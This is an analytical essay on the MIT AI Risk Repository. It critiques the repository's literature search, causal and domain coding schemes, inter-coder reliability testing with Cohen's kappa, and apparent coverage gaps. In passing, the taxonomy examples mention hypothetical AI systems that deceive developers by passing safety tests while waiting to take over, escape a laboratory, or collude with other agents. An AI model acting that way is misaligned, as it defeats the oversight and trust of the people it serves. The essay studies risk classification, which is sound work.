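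Even Slattery and colleagues refer to 1,725 "distinct risks" in the introduction to their journal article, although they correctly call them categories and subcategories in the results section. The database in its current form does not show how many distinct risks it contains.

### How other reviews were designed

Earlier systematic reviews covered particular kinds of AI. McLean and colleagues (2023) reviewed the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities, and Hagendorff (2024) mapped the ethics of generative AI. Both were literature reviews rather than meta-reviews. The MIT team found them in its database search and included them among its 74 documents.

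Reviews with a narrower subject can screen documents more carefully. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), three researchers independently screened titles and abstracts from a pool of 1,781 documents and selected 86. The paper identifies 13 categories of risk to whole societies or economies, and 50 sources of those risks. Its screening guarded against human error better than the MIT team's did, but the taxonomy is not an independent check on the Repository, because Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both projects and the taxonomy is one of the Repository's 74 documents.

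*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research on AI safety, supplemented by citation chasing. It covers the risks that researchers work on, which may differ from those that people put on lists. Peer review offers some protection against careless work, but requiring it would have excluded 41 of the Repository's 74 documents, which are preprints or reports.

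*agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, saved time by selecting 85 papers and reports by judgement rather than trying to find everything. Two language models from different families then independently coded 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks, along with 30 incidents. Two coders are better than one, but a hand-picked sample gives no way to estimate what is missing. The sample was meant for finding characteristics of agents that sources mention often, and it suits that purpose. It would not support a claim about how rarely the literature mentions something. The 23 sources include the Repository and at least three documents that are also in it, so the same list can count twice.

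Some syntheses have a much smaller base. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), for instance, rests on 13 documents.

### A checklist for judging a search

- **Coverage:** Did the researchers look where governments, companies and think tanks publish, and in which languages?
- **Search terms:** Which common words for a risk or a list are missing?
- **Recall:** How did they decide to stop, and did they test the result on known documents that had played no part in tuning the search?
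- **Rules:** Which rules did they add late, and how many documents did each one remove?
- **Date:** When did they last run the full search? The date of the latest addition can be much more recent.
- **Extraction:** Did two people extract the same documents independently, and to the same depth?
- **Duplicates:** Did they group successive editions and related papers before calculating percentages?

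## Coding risks by cause, intent and timing

After copying the risk entries into a spreadsheet, the MIT team built separate taxonomies to sort them by cause and by harm, because the source frameworks are divided in the same way and one set of categories couldn't hold both. For causes, it started from the eight pathways in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The paper gives examples of each pathway. The MIT team dates it to 2016, when it appeared in workshop proceedings.

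| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) A programmer, tester or even janitor sabotages the software | (b) A hacker reverses a sign in the system's objective, so that it maximises cancer cases |
| By mistake | (c) The designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | (d) The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | (e) People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien radio signal | (f) A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
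| Independently | (g) The system improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals | (h) A superhuman system passes every safety test while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy calls the first three causes external and the fourth internal, because in the fourth the system modifies itself. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out that the table covers every path to a dangerous system, whatever its likelihood or severity, so an alien signal gets as much space as a programming error. Yampolskiy himself thought deliberately malevolent design was the most important problem in AI safety, partly because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault.

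He also acknowledged three weaknesses in the table. A system can acquire dangerous properties both before and after deployment. Most problems would fit several cells, so he put each one where he thought it was most likely to occur. He called the line between the two stages "very blurry" for a system that keeps improving itself, and suggested asking instead whether the system had reached human-level abilities. The MIT team had the same three difficulties when it applied the table to other people's lists.

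### Best-fit framework synthesis

The team adapted the table using best-fit framework synthesis, a method from health research. Carroll, Booth and Cooper used it in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis* (2011) to review 20 papers on what adults think about taking substances that might prevent bowel cancer. They sorted the papers' findings under 14 themes from an existing model and added new themes for the findings that did not fit.

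In the MIT team's version, the steps are:

1. Choose a published framework that suits the purpose.
2. Define its categories clearly enough for someone to code with them.
3. Code a sample of entries.
4. Look for common themes in the entries that don't fit, and change the categories to accommodate them.
5. Repeat with more entries until the categories stop changing.

Starting with a borrowed framework is quicker than building categories from nothing, because much of the material usually fits at the first attempt. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought this approach especially suitable for urgent policy questions, where a quick answer is worth some loss of depth. But the framework also influences what researchers notice. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to limit the effect by coding the exact wording of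 each entry.

The choice of starting framework therefore matters a good deal. *"Best fit" framework synthesis* (Carroll, Booth and colleagues, 2013) describes a later review of employees' views on giving up smoking. The reviewers searched separately for existing models and found five that were equally relevant. They had no evidence for preferring one, so they combined all five. The MIT team had several causal frameworks in its collection, including one by Critch and Russell on risks to whole societies, but it picked only Yampolskiy's. The team said it chose that paper because it was highly cited, simple and comprehensive, and defined its categories well enough.

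Simplicity is a fair reason, but the citation count is a weaker one. The paper ranked fifth in the original collection with 116 citations, but it was older than most of the others. In a November 2025 list of the 20 most cited documents, it ranks seventeenth and has the fewest citations per year. Yampolskiy also never defined "deployment", although half of his table depends on it, so the MIT team had to supply a definition.

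### How eight pathways became three questions

Before coding anything, the team separated Yampolskiy's "cause" into two factors, because "on purpose" describes an intention and "independently" describes where the danger comes from. With timing, that made three factors:

- **Cause:** internal to the AI system, external, both, or unclear
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, both, environmental, or unclear
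- **Timing:** pre-deployment, post-deployment, both, or unclear

The team then matched the new factors to the old pathways. "On purpose" became external and intentional, and "by mistake" external and unintentional. "Independently" became internal and unintentional, so an AI system that turned against people through its own development counted as an unintended outcome. The final taxonomy usually codes this case as intentional.

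Three authors made the first revision after coding a set of entries and finding "cause" so broad that it seemed to include intent and timing. They had been using it to record who or what acted, so they renamed it "actor" and gave it the levels AI, human, other and ambiguous. They separated "other" from "ambiguous" because one paper mentions aliens, which are clearly specified but neither human nor AI. They also moved "environmental" out of intent because they had used it only when an entry had no actor, and replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" because a coder could easily confuse "unclear" with "unintentional".

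In the second revision, two authors coded another set of entries and decided that most of the clearly worded ones needed only two levels per factor. They kept those two levels and put everything else into a third, "Other".

The third revision followed a review by four experts and potential users. One objected that "actor" treated AI tools as agents, arguing that a gun is not an actor even though people use guns to kill. The team changed the word to "entity" and rewrote the definitions of intent, which two coders had found vague and somewhat circular. Another expert wanted severity and probability added, but the team left that for later work.

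The change from "actor" to "entity" only partly worked. An entity can be a tool, but the definition still attributes a risk to AI when it results from "a decision or action made by an AI system", and tools don't make decisions. A coder who follows the gun example could reasonably attribute nearly every risk from present-day software to a human.

The second revision had a larger drawback. It cut the number of possible combinations from 80 to 27, which makes the database much easier to filter, but "Other" now combines entries with two stated answers and entries with none. For example, a risk described as arising both before and after deployment gets the same timing code as a risk described with no mention of timing.

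### The coding rules

The finished Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each entry.

| Factor | Level | When a coder uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by people causes the risk |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal |
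| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal |
| | Other | The entry doesn't make the intent clear |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before deployment |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment |
| | Other | The entry doesn't give a clear time |

Four rules govern its use:

- Code what the source presents as the cause, even if the real cause is probably different.
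- Choose exactly one level for each factor.
- Choose "Other" if the entry fits two levels or doesn't specify one.
- Treat a system as deployed when end users, and not only its developers, are using it.

Anyone applying the scheme should take these rules from the journal article. The short definitions on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website apply "Other" only to entries that don't specify intent or timing. They omit the rule about entries that fit two levels, so someone who reads only the website might pick whichever level seems more important.

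The MIT rule for deployment also differs from Yampolskiy's usage in at least one case. He imagines activists helping an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory, though its makers never intended to release it, and classifies this as post-deployment. Under the MIT rule, the escape itself happens before deployment because the system has no end users.

### Coding four entries

Slattery and colleagues use the following four entries as examples and code one factor in each. The other codes follow from the rules.

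The team gives "AI may be used to create bioweapons" as an example of a post-deployment risk. The entity is human because "may be used" implies a user, and the intent is coded as intentional because building a weapon is a goal. Even for this easy entry, the coder has to infer a user whom the text doesn't mention.

The team codes the risk **"AI could be deliberately designed to be biased against some groups"** as intentional, which follows from the word "deliberately". The entity is human because the rules list malicious design among human actions. The timing is pre-deployment because design comes before release.

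The software tools for building large language models (LLMs) are complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". The team codes the entity as "Other" because either a human or an AI system could exploit the tools. Intent is also "Other" because the entry doesn't specify whether the threat is deliberate. Developers use the tools before release, but the threat is to a finished model and could materialise before or after release, so timing is "Other" too.

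**"AI trained with incomplete data may accidentally be biased against some groups"** is the hardest of these examples to code. The word "accidentally" supports the team's choice of "Unintentional" for intent. The entity is less clear. Under the rules, choosing poor training data counts as a human action, which supports "Human". But the entry doesn't mention anyone choosing the data, and the team's own explanation of unintentional risks includes an AI system "inadvertently developing biases" because its data were incomplete, which supports "AI". The timing is also hard to code, because training happens before deployment and the unfair treatment mostly happens afterwards.

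| Entry | Entity | Intent | Timing | Share of all entries with this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | 18% |
| Deliberate bias | Human | Intentional | Pre-deployment | 2% |
| Software tools | Other | Other | Other | 8% |
| Incomplete data, emphasising the data | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | 3% |
| Incomplete data, emphasising the behaviour | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | 14% |

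Two careful coders could code the last entry differently on two of the three factors, and each could cite the written rules in support.

### What the codes add up to

The coders could classify 1,480 entries this way. The totals have changed somewhat since the first version of the database.

| Factor | Level | 2024 version | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
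| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

The largest change is in the share of risks attributed to AI. In 2024 the team reported that AI systems caused most of the listed risks, but by 2026 AI and humans had nearly equal shares. Unless the coders revised their earlier codes, the later frameworks must have named AI as the cause much less often than the earlier ones. This might reflect a change in how people write about AI risk, or equally the switch from a database search to recommendations or a gradual change in how the coders applied the rules. Without duplicate coding, nobody can separate these explanations.

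Two combinations of cause, intent and timing make up about a third of the database. In 18% of entries, humans cause a risk intentionally after deployment, as when a criminal uses a chatbot for fraud. In 14%, an AI system causes one unintentionally after deployment, as when a chatbot gives false medical advice. These are close to the popular division of AI risk into misuse and accidents, so the frameworks as a group seem to be organised around it.

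Only about half of the entries have a definite answer for cause, intent and timing. The rest are coded "Other" at least once, and 8%, or nearly 120 entries, are coded "Other" for all three. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem for classifying AI incidents, which is whether categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be informative. The Causal Taxonomy covers every case without overlap, but only by using "Other", which leaves some information missing for about half the database.

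The low pre-deployment figure also needs careful interpretation. Slattery and colleagues say the right balance would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, and they didn't collect evidence on that, but they suggest the gap may deserve attention. The gap looks smaller when counting documents instead of entries, since 46 of the 74 documents (62%) contain at least one pre-deployment risk. Most documents therefore mention such risks, but devote few entries to them.

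The article contains a few small inconsistencies. The share of entries attributed to humans is 38% in the results but 37% in the advice to regulators. A supplementary note describes AI's 42% as "a majority", although it is only the largest share. Several of the percentages given for documents don't match the counts printed beside them. For example, 46 of 74 appears as 59%. These errors don't affect the broad pattern, but it's worth checking any number against the tables before quoting it.

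### Who causes unfair discrimination

The coders attributed 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and only 13% to humans. They placed 61% after deployment and 16% before it. Yet in describing this subdomain, the team emphasises that humans program the systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it, and that their beliefs affect every stage of the work.

The codes and the description can both be right, because the coders recorded how authors phrase the risk. Authors more often write that a model discriminates than that a company trained a hiring model on ten years of biased decisions and didn't check the result. The 71% measures how frameworks word risks and is weak evidence of who could have prevented the harm.

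Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human share of risks through training requirements and the AI share through technical standards. For discrimination, a regulator who followed this advice would concentrate on the model and might neglect the people who chose its data. Slattery and colleagues also tell developers that many "AI risks" require human intervention during design, development or governance. This second point is the better guide, so the entity code shouldn't determine who has to act.

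The timing code has a related problem. Yampolskiy asked when a system *became* dangerous, and biased training data would make it so before release. The MIT definition depends on when the risk *occurs*, which could mean either when the fault enters the system or when someone suffers from it. The team's example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, where the fault precedes the attack. By that example, bias from training data should be pre-deployment too. But the coders mostly put discrimination after deployment, presumably because the entries describe the unfair treatment, not the training.

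Some of the gap between 13% and 62% may therefore come from authors describing harms instead of the faults behind them. Separate columns for when the fault arises and when the harm occurs would show how much. Developers need the first to decide where to put their checks, and anyone planning compensation for victims needs the second.

### Whose intention counts

In the subdomain covering AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, the coders marked 52% of entries as intentional and 14% as unintentional. They marked 51% of entries as both intentional and caused by AI, so in nearly all the intentional entries the intent belongs to the AI system rather than to a malicious person.

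Yampolskiy's cell (h), the system that passes its safety tests while waiting to take over, shows how this happens. Its developers neither wanted nor expected the takeover, but the system expects it and deceives them to achieve its goal. The final definition of "intentional" refers to an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, without specifying whose goal. A coder who has already chosen AI as the entity would naturally consider the AI's goal and code the case as intentional. In the team's first version of the scheme, the same case was internal and unintentional.

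A good argument for the change is that a system that hides its aims from its developers needs different safeguards from one that fails on unfamiliar data, and coding both as unintentional would conceal the difference. The final scheme separates them fairly well, with only 5% of the entries about AI systems that lack capability or robustness coded as intentional.

Intentional risks make up 35% of the database, but this figure combines the intentions of different entities. Entries where humans act intentionally make up about 23% of the database. Another 8% or slightly more concern the intentions of AI systems, and the remainder have "Other" as the entity. About a quarter of the intentional entries therefore describe something that no law against misuse could deter. Readers who see only the overall figure will probably think of criminals, propagandists and hostile governments. Filtering by entity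 and intent together avoids this confusion.

### Objections and the authors' replies

**Humans and AI often cause harm together.** Suppose a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system because its earlier answers were good. Neither the system's error nor the doctor's failure to catch it would have harmed the patient alone. Slattery and colleagues agree that many risks emerge from such interactions and that assigning them to one side simplifies reality. Coders could choose "Other" for mixed cases, but how often they did so varied by topic. They chose it for half of the entries about people losing control over their own decisions. For entries about overreliance on AI, they chose "Human" 45% of the time, "AI" 23% and "Other" 32%. Those entries may describe overreliance in different ways, or the coders may have interpreted similar entries differently. Adding a "human and AI together" level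 would preserve information that the team now discards, and coders could apply it using the existing text.

Developers keep retraining their models. A company may release a model, monitor it, retrain it on users' conversations and release it again. A fault introduced by the retraining comes after one deployment and before the next. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories simplify this cycle. Under their definition, the fault counts as post-deployment because the product already has end users. This isn't very helpful, because it puts a training error in the same category as a user's misuse, although the developer could have caught the error with the tests it runs before any release.

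**One person coded each entry.** Three authors shared the coding and discussed entries with the rest of the team when they thought it necessary. This helps with entries that a coder finds difficult, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes or differences in habit between coders. If one coder usually attributed biased output to AI and another to people, the results for a whole framework would depend on who had coded it. In the smoking review by Carroll and colleagues, two reviewers independently coded every paper. That review had only 15 studies, though, while the MIT team would have had to repeat more than 4,400 judgements, three for each of the 1,480 entries. Slattery and colleagues say they calibrated extensively, and accept that duplicate coding would reduce the risk of bias or error.

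Nobody has tested whether outsiders can use the scheme. The authors acknowledge this and recommend a study with coders from outside the team. Such a test has become more important as others adopt the categories. The AI Incident Database already displays automatically generated codes for the same three factors for real incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, that database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. If people disagree about incidents, which usually come with news reports, they are likely to disagree about risk entries of a dozen words.

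### Testing the codes with Cohen's kappa

A user could run a version of the missing test. The user would draw 100 entries at random from the public spreadsheet, hide the published codes, and give the entries and the written rules to two people who had no part in the project. Each would code all 100 entries alone. The user would then compare the two sets of codes with each other, to test whether the rules are clear, and with the published codes, to test whether outsiders would reproduce them.

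Counting how often two coders agree isn't enough, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of entries on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. p_e is the sum, over all categories, of the product of the two coders' shares for each category. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) uses the same formula for two researchers who each coded all 100 videos. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

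The following results for the entity factor are invented, except that the totals for the published codes match the real percentages.

| Published code | Outsider: Human | Outsider: AI | Outsider: Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 32 | 2 | 4 | 38 |
| AI | 8 | 30 | 4 | 42 |
| Other | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 36 | 20 | 100 |

The outsider agrees with the published code on 32 + 30 + 12 = 74 entries, so p_o = 0.74. Chance agreement is:

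p_e = (0.38 × 0.44) + (0.42 × 0.36) + (0.20 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

Kappa is then:

κ = (0.74 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.59

On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch (1977), kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". These labels are conventions, and 100 entries are too few to choose between them here, since the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.73. Estimates from smaller samples are much less precise. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 for two people who rated seven items, and calculates that changing one rating would move it by about 0.13. The paper sensibly also reports the raw agreement.

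Raw agreement can also mislead when one category dominates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90% of items but kappa is only 0.44. Both raters pass nearly everything, so they would agree on 82% of items by chance. Timing in the Repository has a milder form of this problem. The Repository codes 62% of entries as after deployment and 13% as before, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about 13 pre-deployment entries, too few to show whether coders can recognise them.

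One solution is to oversample the rare category. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did this for a type of claim that made up 5.7% of its data, taking half of its test records from that type. As the paper notes, the resulting kappa applies only to the enriched sample, not to the whole dataset. A user of the Repository could test timing on 50 pre-deployment entries and 50 others, and report the result separately from that of the random sample.

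Agreement is also lower on combinations of factors than on single factors. If outsiders matched the published codes 74% of the time on each factor, and their disagreements were independent, they would match on all three factors for about 41% of entries (0.74³). The real figure would probably be higher, because vague entries tend to cause disagreement on every factor at once. Still, filtering for a combination such as human, unintentional and pre-deployment is likely to produce more errors than the separate kappas suggest.

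Kappa measures whether coders apply the rules in the same way, and the rules are about an author's wording. Two coders who follow that wording can agree perfectly that AI is the cause when a person chose the data, so a high kappa would not resolve the objection about discrimination.

The pattern of disagreements is often more useful than the score. In the invented table, the most common disagreement is over eight entries attributed to AI in the database but to humans by the outsider. If most of these entries concerned training data, the rules would need a sentence on whether to attribute a fault learned from data to the model or to the people who trained it. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a check of one author's classification of software defects, where most disagreements about category fell on a single boundary. Its second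 opinions came from language models, which the paper does not treat as a substitute for human coders. After adding the sentence, the user would need to repeat the test on new entries, because coders who have discussed the old ones will agree about them even if the rule has not improved.

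## Sorting risks by kind of harm and finding the gaps

Very different harms can have the same causal codes, so the Causal Taxonomy can't show whether frameworks overlook bioweapons, for example. To reveal such gaps, Slattery and colleagues built the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts entries by kind of hazard or harm. Most entries appear in both taxonomies, so users can also look up which causes the sources give for a particular harm.

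### From six areas of risk to seven domains

The team again borrowed a framework and revised it until the entries fitted. It chose Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 list of language-model risks because the list and its companion papers were among the most cited in the collection, its headings were common in other frameworks, and it had been updated several times. Weidinger and colleagues labelled ten of their 20 risks as observed and ten as anticipated. The Domain Taxonomy's categories don't show whether a harm has happened yet.

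One author coded the 777 entries of the first version in three rounds. Among the first 100, the entries that most often didn't fit the existing domains described faults in AI systems and weaknesses in their security. The team added a seventh domain for system capability and safety, and new subdomains such as competition between developers and governance failure. After another 100 entries, it reworded the labels to cover more than language models. It also added AI welfare, reasoning that "safety" could include the safety of AI systems from people. After the remaining 577, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those with dangerous capabilities, bringing the total to 23 subdomains. It split the two because a system could be able to do harm without tending to do so.

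Lethal autonomous weapons had their own subcategory after the first round. The team later grouped them with cyberattacks and mass harm because people usually use such weapons deliberately, although it accepts that they could also malfunction.

The April 2025 update added a twenty-fourth subdomain, multi-agent risks. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary of the update by the law firm Burges Salmon, links the addition to recent research on how AI agents interact. The MIT team's description draws on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which had examined the subject at length two months earlier. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they share a goal, compete destructively when their goals differ, or cooperate in ways people don't want, for instance by colluding in a market. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions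 for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, though all had the goal of clearing a path. Each model might have worked well among others like it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out more generally that safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system, which is a good reason for a separate category.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents | Share of entries |
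|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% | 14% |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 67% | 13% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 47% | 5% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and manipulation | 73% | 16% |
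| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 52% | 7% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Conflicting goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 78% | 26% |

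The seventh domain began as a place for entries that didn't fit Weidinger's list, and it is now the largest and most mixed. A framework can count towards the 78% because it covers the risk of AI systems seeking power or the risk of their making mistakes on unfamiliar data. The subdomain figures are more useful here. Of the documents, 56% mention a lack of capability or robustness, and 49% mention AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

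In the journal article, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 covers fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website swaps the two numbers. Anyone combining data by subdomain number should therefore check the labels first.

### One place for each entry

Many risks belong to more than one subdomain, but the coders had to choose the most relevant one. The team cites AI-generated disinformation as a difficult case. It could go under misinformation because it is false, or under malicious actors because someone spreads it on purpose.

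Weidinger and colleagues had already drawn a line between the two, and the MIT team kept it. A falsehood that a model produces without malicious intent from its user is misinformation. Deliberate deception is a malicious use. Four invented entries show how this works:

- "A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose" goes under false or misleading information.
- "A government uses a language model to write thousands of false posts about an election" goes under disinformation, surveillance and influence.
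- "A criminal clones a voice to ask a relative for money" goes under fraud.
- "People see so much AI-generated clickbait that they stop trusting the news" goes under pollution of the information ecosystem.

A fifth entry, "AI-generated disinformation destroys trust in elections", describes a deliberate act that affects all of society. A coder would probably file it with the election posts, so the counts for misinformation would leave out the loss of trust.

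The coders seem to have distinguished intentional from unintentional risks fairly consistently. They marked 89% of the entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence as intentional and none as unintentional. They marked 9% of the entries on false or misleading information as intentional, although that category is by definition inadvertent.

The drawback is that a risk's domain depends partly on intention, which the Causal Taxonomy already records. A voter who believes a false story about a polling station may lose the chance to vote whether a chatbot made an error or a campaign planted the story, but the two cases fall in different domains, so someone studying that harm has to search both.

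The rule also lowers the coverage figures. The interim and full versions of the *International AI Safety Report* both count as not covering misinformation, yet both have entries in the disinformation, surveillance and influence subdomain. According to the published table, 49 documents, or about two-thirds, have an entry in that subdomain or in the misinformation domain. Some of those 49 may mention only surveillance, but the 47% figure for misinformation still makes false information look more neglected than it is. Recording a second category where one applies would solve this, but the shares would no longer add up to 100% unless users counted only the first category.

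### How much each framework covers

The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, a 2024 paper by Gipiškis and colleagues on general-purpose AI, covers 20. It has no entries on unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort or AI welfare.

A framework covers a subdomain if it has even one entry there, so high coverage is easier to reach than it sounds. Two documents together cover all 24 subdomains. Weidinger's 2022 list covers 13, and Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy of systemic risks covers 18, including the 11 that Weidinger's list lacks. The Domain Taxonomy grew out of Weidinger's list and shares two authors with Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy, which helps explain the full coverage.

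Scores also depend on how finely the team divided each topic. A framework with separate entries for malware, bioweapons and autonomous drones gets credit for only one subdomain, while one that distinguishes unfair decisions from poor performance in some languages gets credit for two.

The share of documents and the share of entries can give very different impressions of the same subdomain. Multiplying the published shares by the 72 documents and 1,506 entries that the team could place, then dividing entries by documents, gives a rough number of entries per document.

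| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Entries per document that mentions it (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% | 9 |
| Toxic content | 33% | 8% | 5 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% | 3 |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 6% | 2 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% | 1 |

Unfair discrimination appears in nine times as many documents as multi-agent risks but has only about twice as many entries. Competition between developers appears in three times as many documents as multi-agent risks but has fewer entries. All the multi-agent entries come from five documents, and a large part of them probably come from the report by Hammond and colleagues, which covers only multi-agent risks. The share of documents is the better measure of how widely authors recognise a risk, because the share of entries mostly reflects how finely a few of them divide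 it.

### What a gap can mean

Slattery told MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that he worried about "collective blind spots" among decision-makers. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare may be examples, since they appear in only 7% and 3% of documents respectively, but a risk can appear in few documents for reasons other than neglect.

Some documents may not have been coded for multi-agent risks, because that subdomain was added later. The team had included 56 documents before the update that created it, and none of them has an entry there. Of the 18 documents the team has added since, five do. If the earlier 56 mentioned the subject as often, about 16 of them would have an entry.

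Even if authors started writing about interacting agents only recently, that can't easily explain the whole difference. Among documents from 2024, none of the 15 in the older group of 56 has a multi-agent entry, but two of the six in the newer group of 18 do. The numbers are small, and people may have recommended the later documents because they covered new subjects, but the pattern suggests that the date of coding matters as well as the date of writing. Slattery and colleagues cite Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 work on AI assistants when they mention multi-agent systems, although that work has no entry in the subdomain. Their supplementary account of how the taxonomy developed stops at 23 subdomains, so it is unclear whether anyone rechecked the older entries. Two coders could settle this by searching those entries for collusion, conflict between agents and similar risks.

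AI welfare doesn't have this problem, because it has had a subdomain since the first release. Only two documents mention it: a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues and the systemic-risk taxonomy. The published percentages for its causes are all thirds, which is consistent with there being three entries.

**Some authors limit their scope on purpose.** Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks focus on language models, and a list of the mistakes a single chatbot can make need not include collusion between agents. Even *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* considers only agents that one organisation controls. It would be fairer to calculate coverage only from documents whose stated scope includes the risk. This would be harder for AI welfare, because an author who defines risk as harm to people excludes AI systems but may not have considered them.

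The review's rules can also create a gap. The team excludes documents about a single category of risk, so a subject with a large literature can still look neglected. Slattery and colleagues cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) when they argue that AI welfare deserves attention, but the paper isn't among the 74 documents. The rule would also seem to exclude specialised work on multi-agent risks, such as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which came out after the latest version of the database. If the team had applied the rule strictly, it would also have excluded Hammond and colleagues' report, leaving four documents on multi-agent risks, though a looser reading might have added many more. A list of rejected documents, with each one's subject and the reason for its rejection, would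 show how much the rule matters.

**Neglect** is the hardest explanation to establish. A neglected risk gets less attention than it deserves, and coverage figures measure only the attention. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* describes multi-agent risks as "novel and under-appreciated", but the foundation works on this subject and could be expected to think so. Good evidence of neglect would be that recent, broad frameworks still omit the risk after someone has recoded them, and that other sources show it to be serious. The team's online tool, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, helps with judging seriousness by showing risk entries, incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. It would be less help with AI welfare, since an incident database is unlikely to record harm to a system that most people don't think can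 suffer.

One partial check comes from outside the frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against the 24 subdomains, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks were again among the five least covered. These documents came from a different collection, so the Repository's selection rules can't explain the result. But most of them are proposals from the US federal government, so they don't represent governments in general, and novelty or scope could still explain the gap.

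The other three subdomains in the bottom five were power centralisation, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort. Between 32% and 41% of the frameworks mention each of these, so the lack of attention may be specific to the governance documents. Governance failure's place near the top is probably misleading, because the Initiative found that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that used the language of governance, as nearly all of these do.

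On this evidence, the 7% figure for multi-agent risks is probably too low, which makes it an unreliable measure of neglect. The case for a real gap is stronger for AI welfare, because that category has been in the database from the start and even the broadest framework omits it.

These figures don't show risks that the taxonomy has no category for. Coghlan and Parker's framework is entirely about harm to animals, but the Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain for it. The coders placed the framework's entries under environmental harm, whose definition gives examples such as the energy use of data centres and the materials in hardware. A reader looking for neglected risks would find that 38% of documents cover environmental harm, but would find no figure for harm to animals.

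### Where the sources agree about causes

Slattery and colleagues also cross-tabulated the two taxonomies. If nearly all the entries in a subdomain have the same causal codes, the sources seem to agree about how the harm comes about.

| Subdomain | Human / AI / Other | Intentional / Unintentional / Other |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 81% / 6% / 13% | 82% / 1% / 17% |
| False or misleading information | 4% / 87% / 9% | 9% / 58% / 32% |
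| Toxic content | 9% / 84% / 7% | 9% / 26% / 64% |
| Power centralisation | 69% / 6% / 25% | 35% / 33% / 31% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 23% / 36% / 41% | 5% / 36% / 59% |

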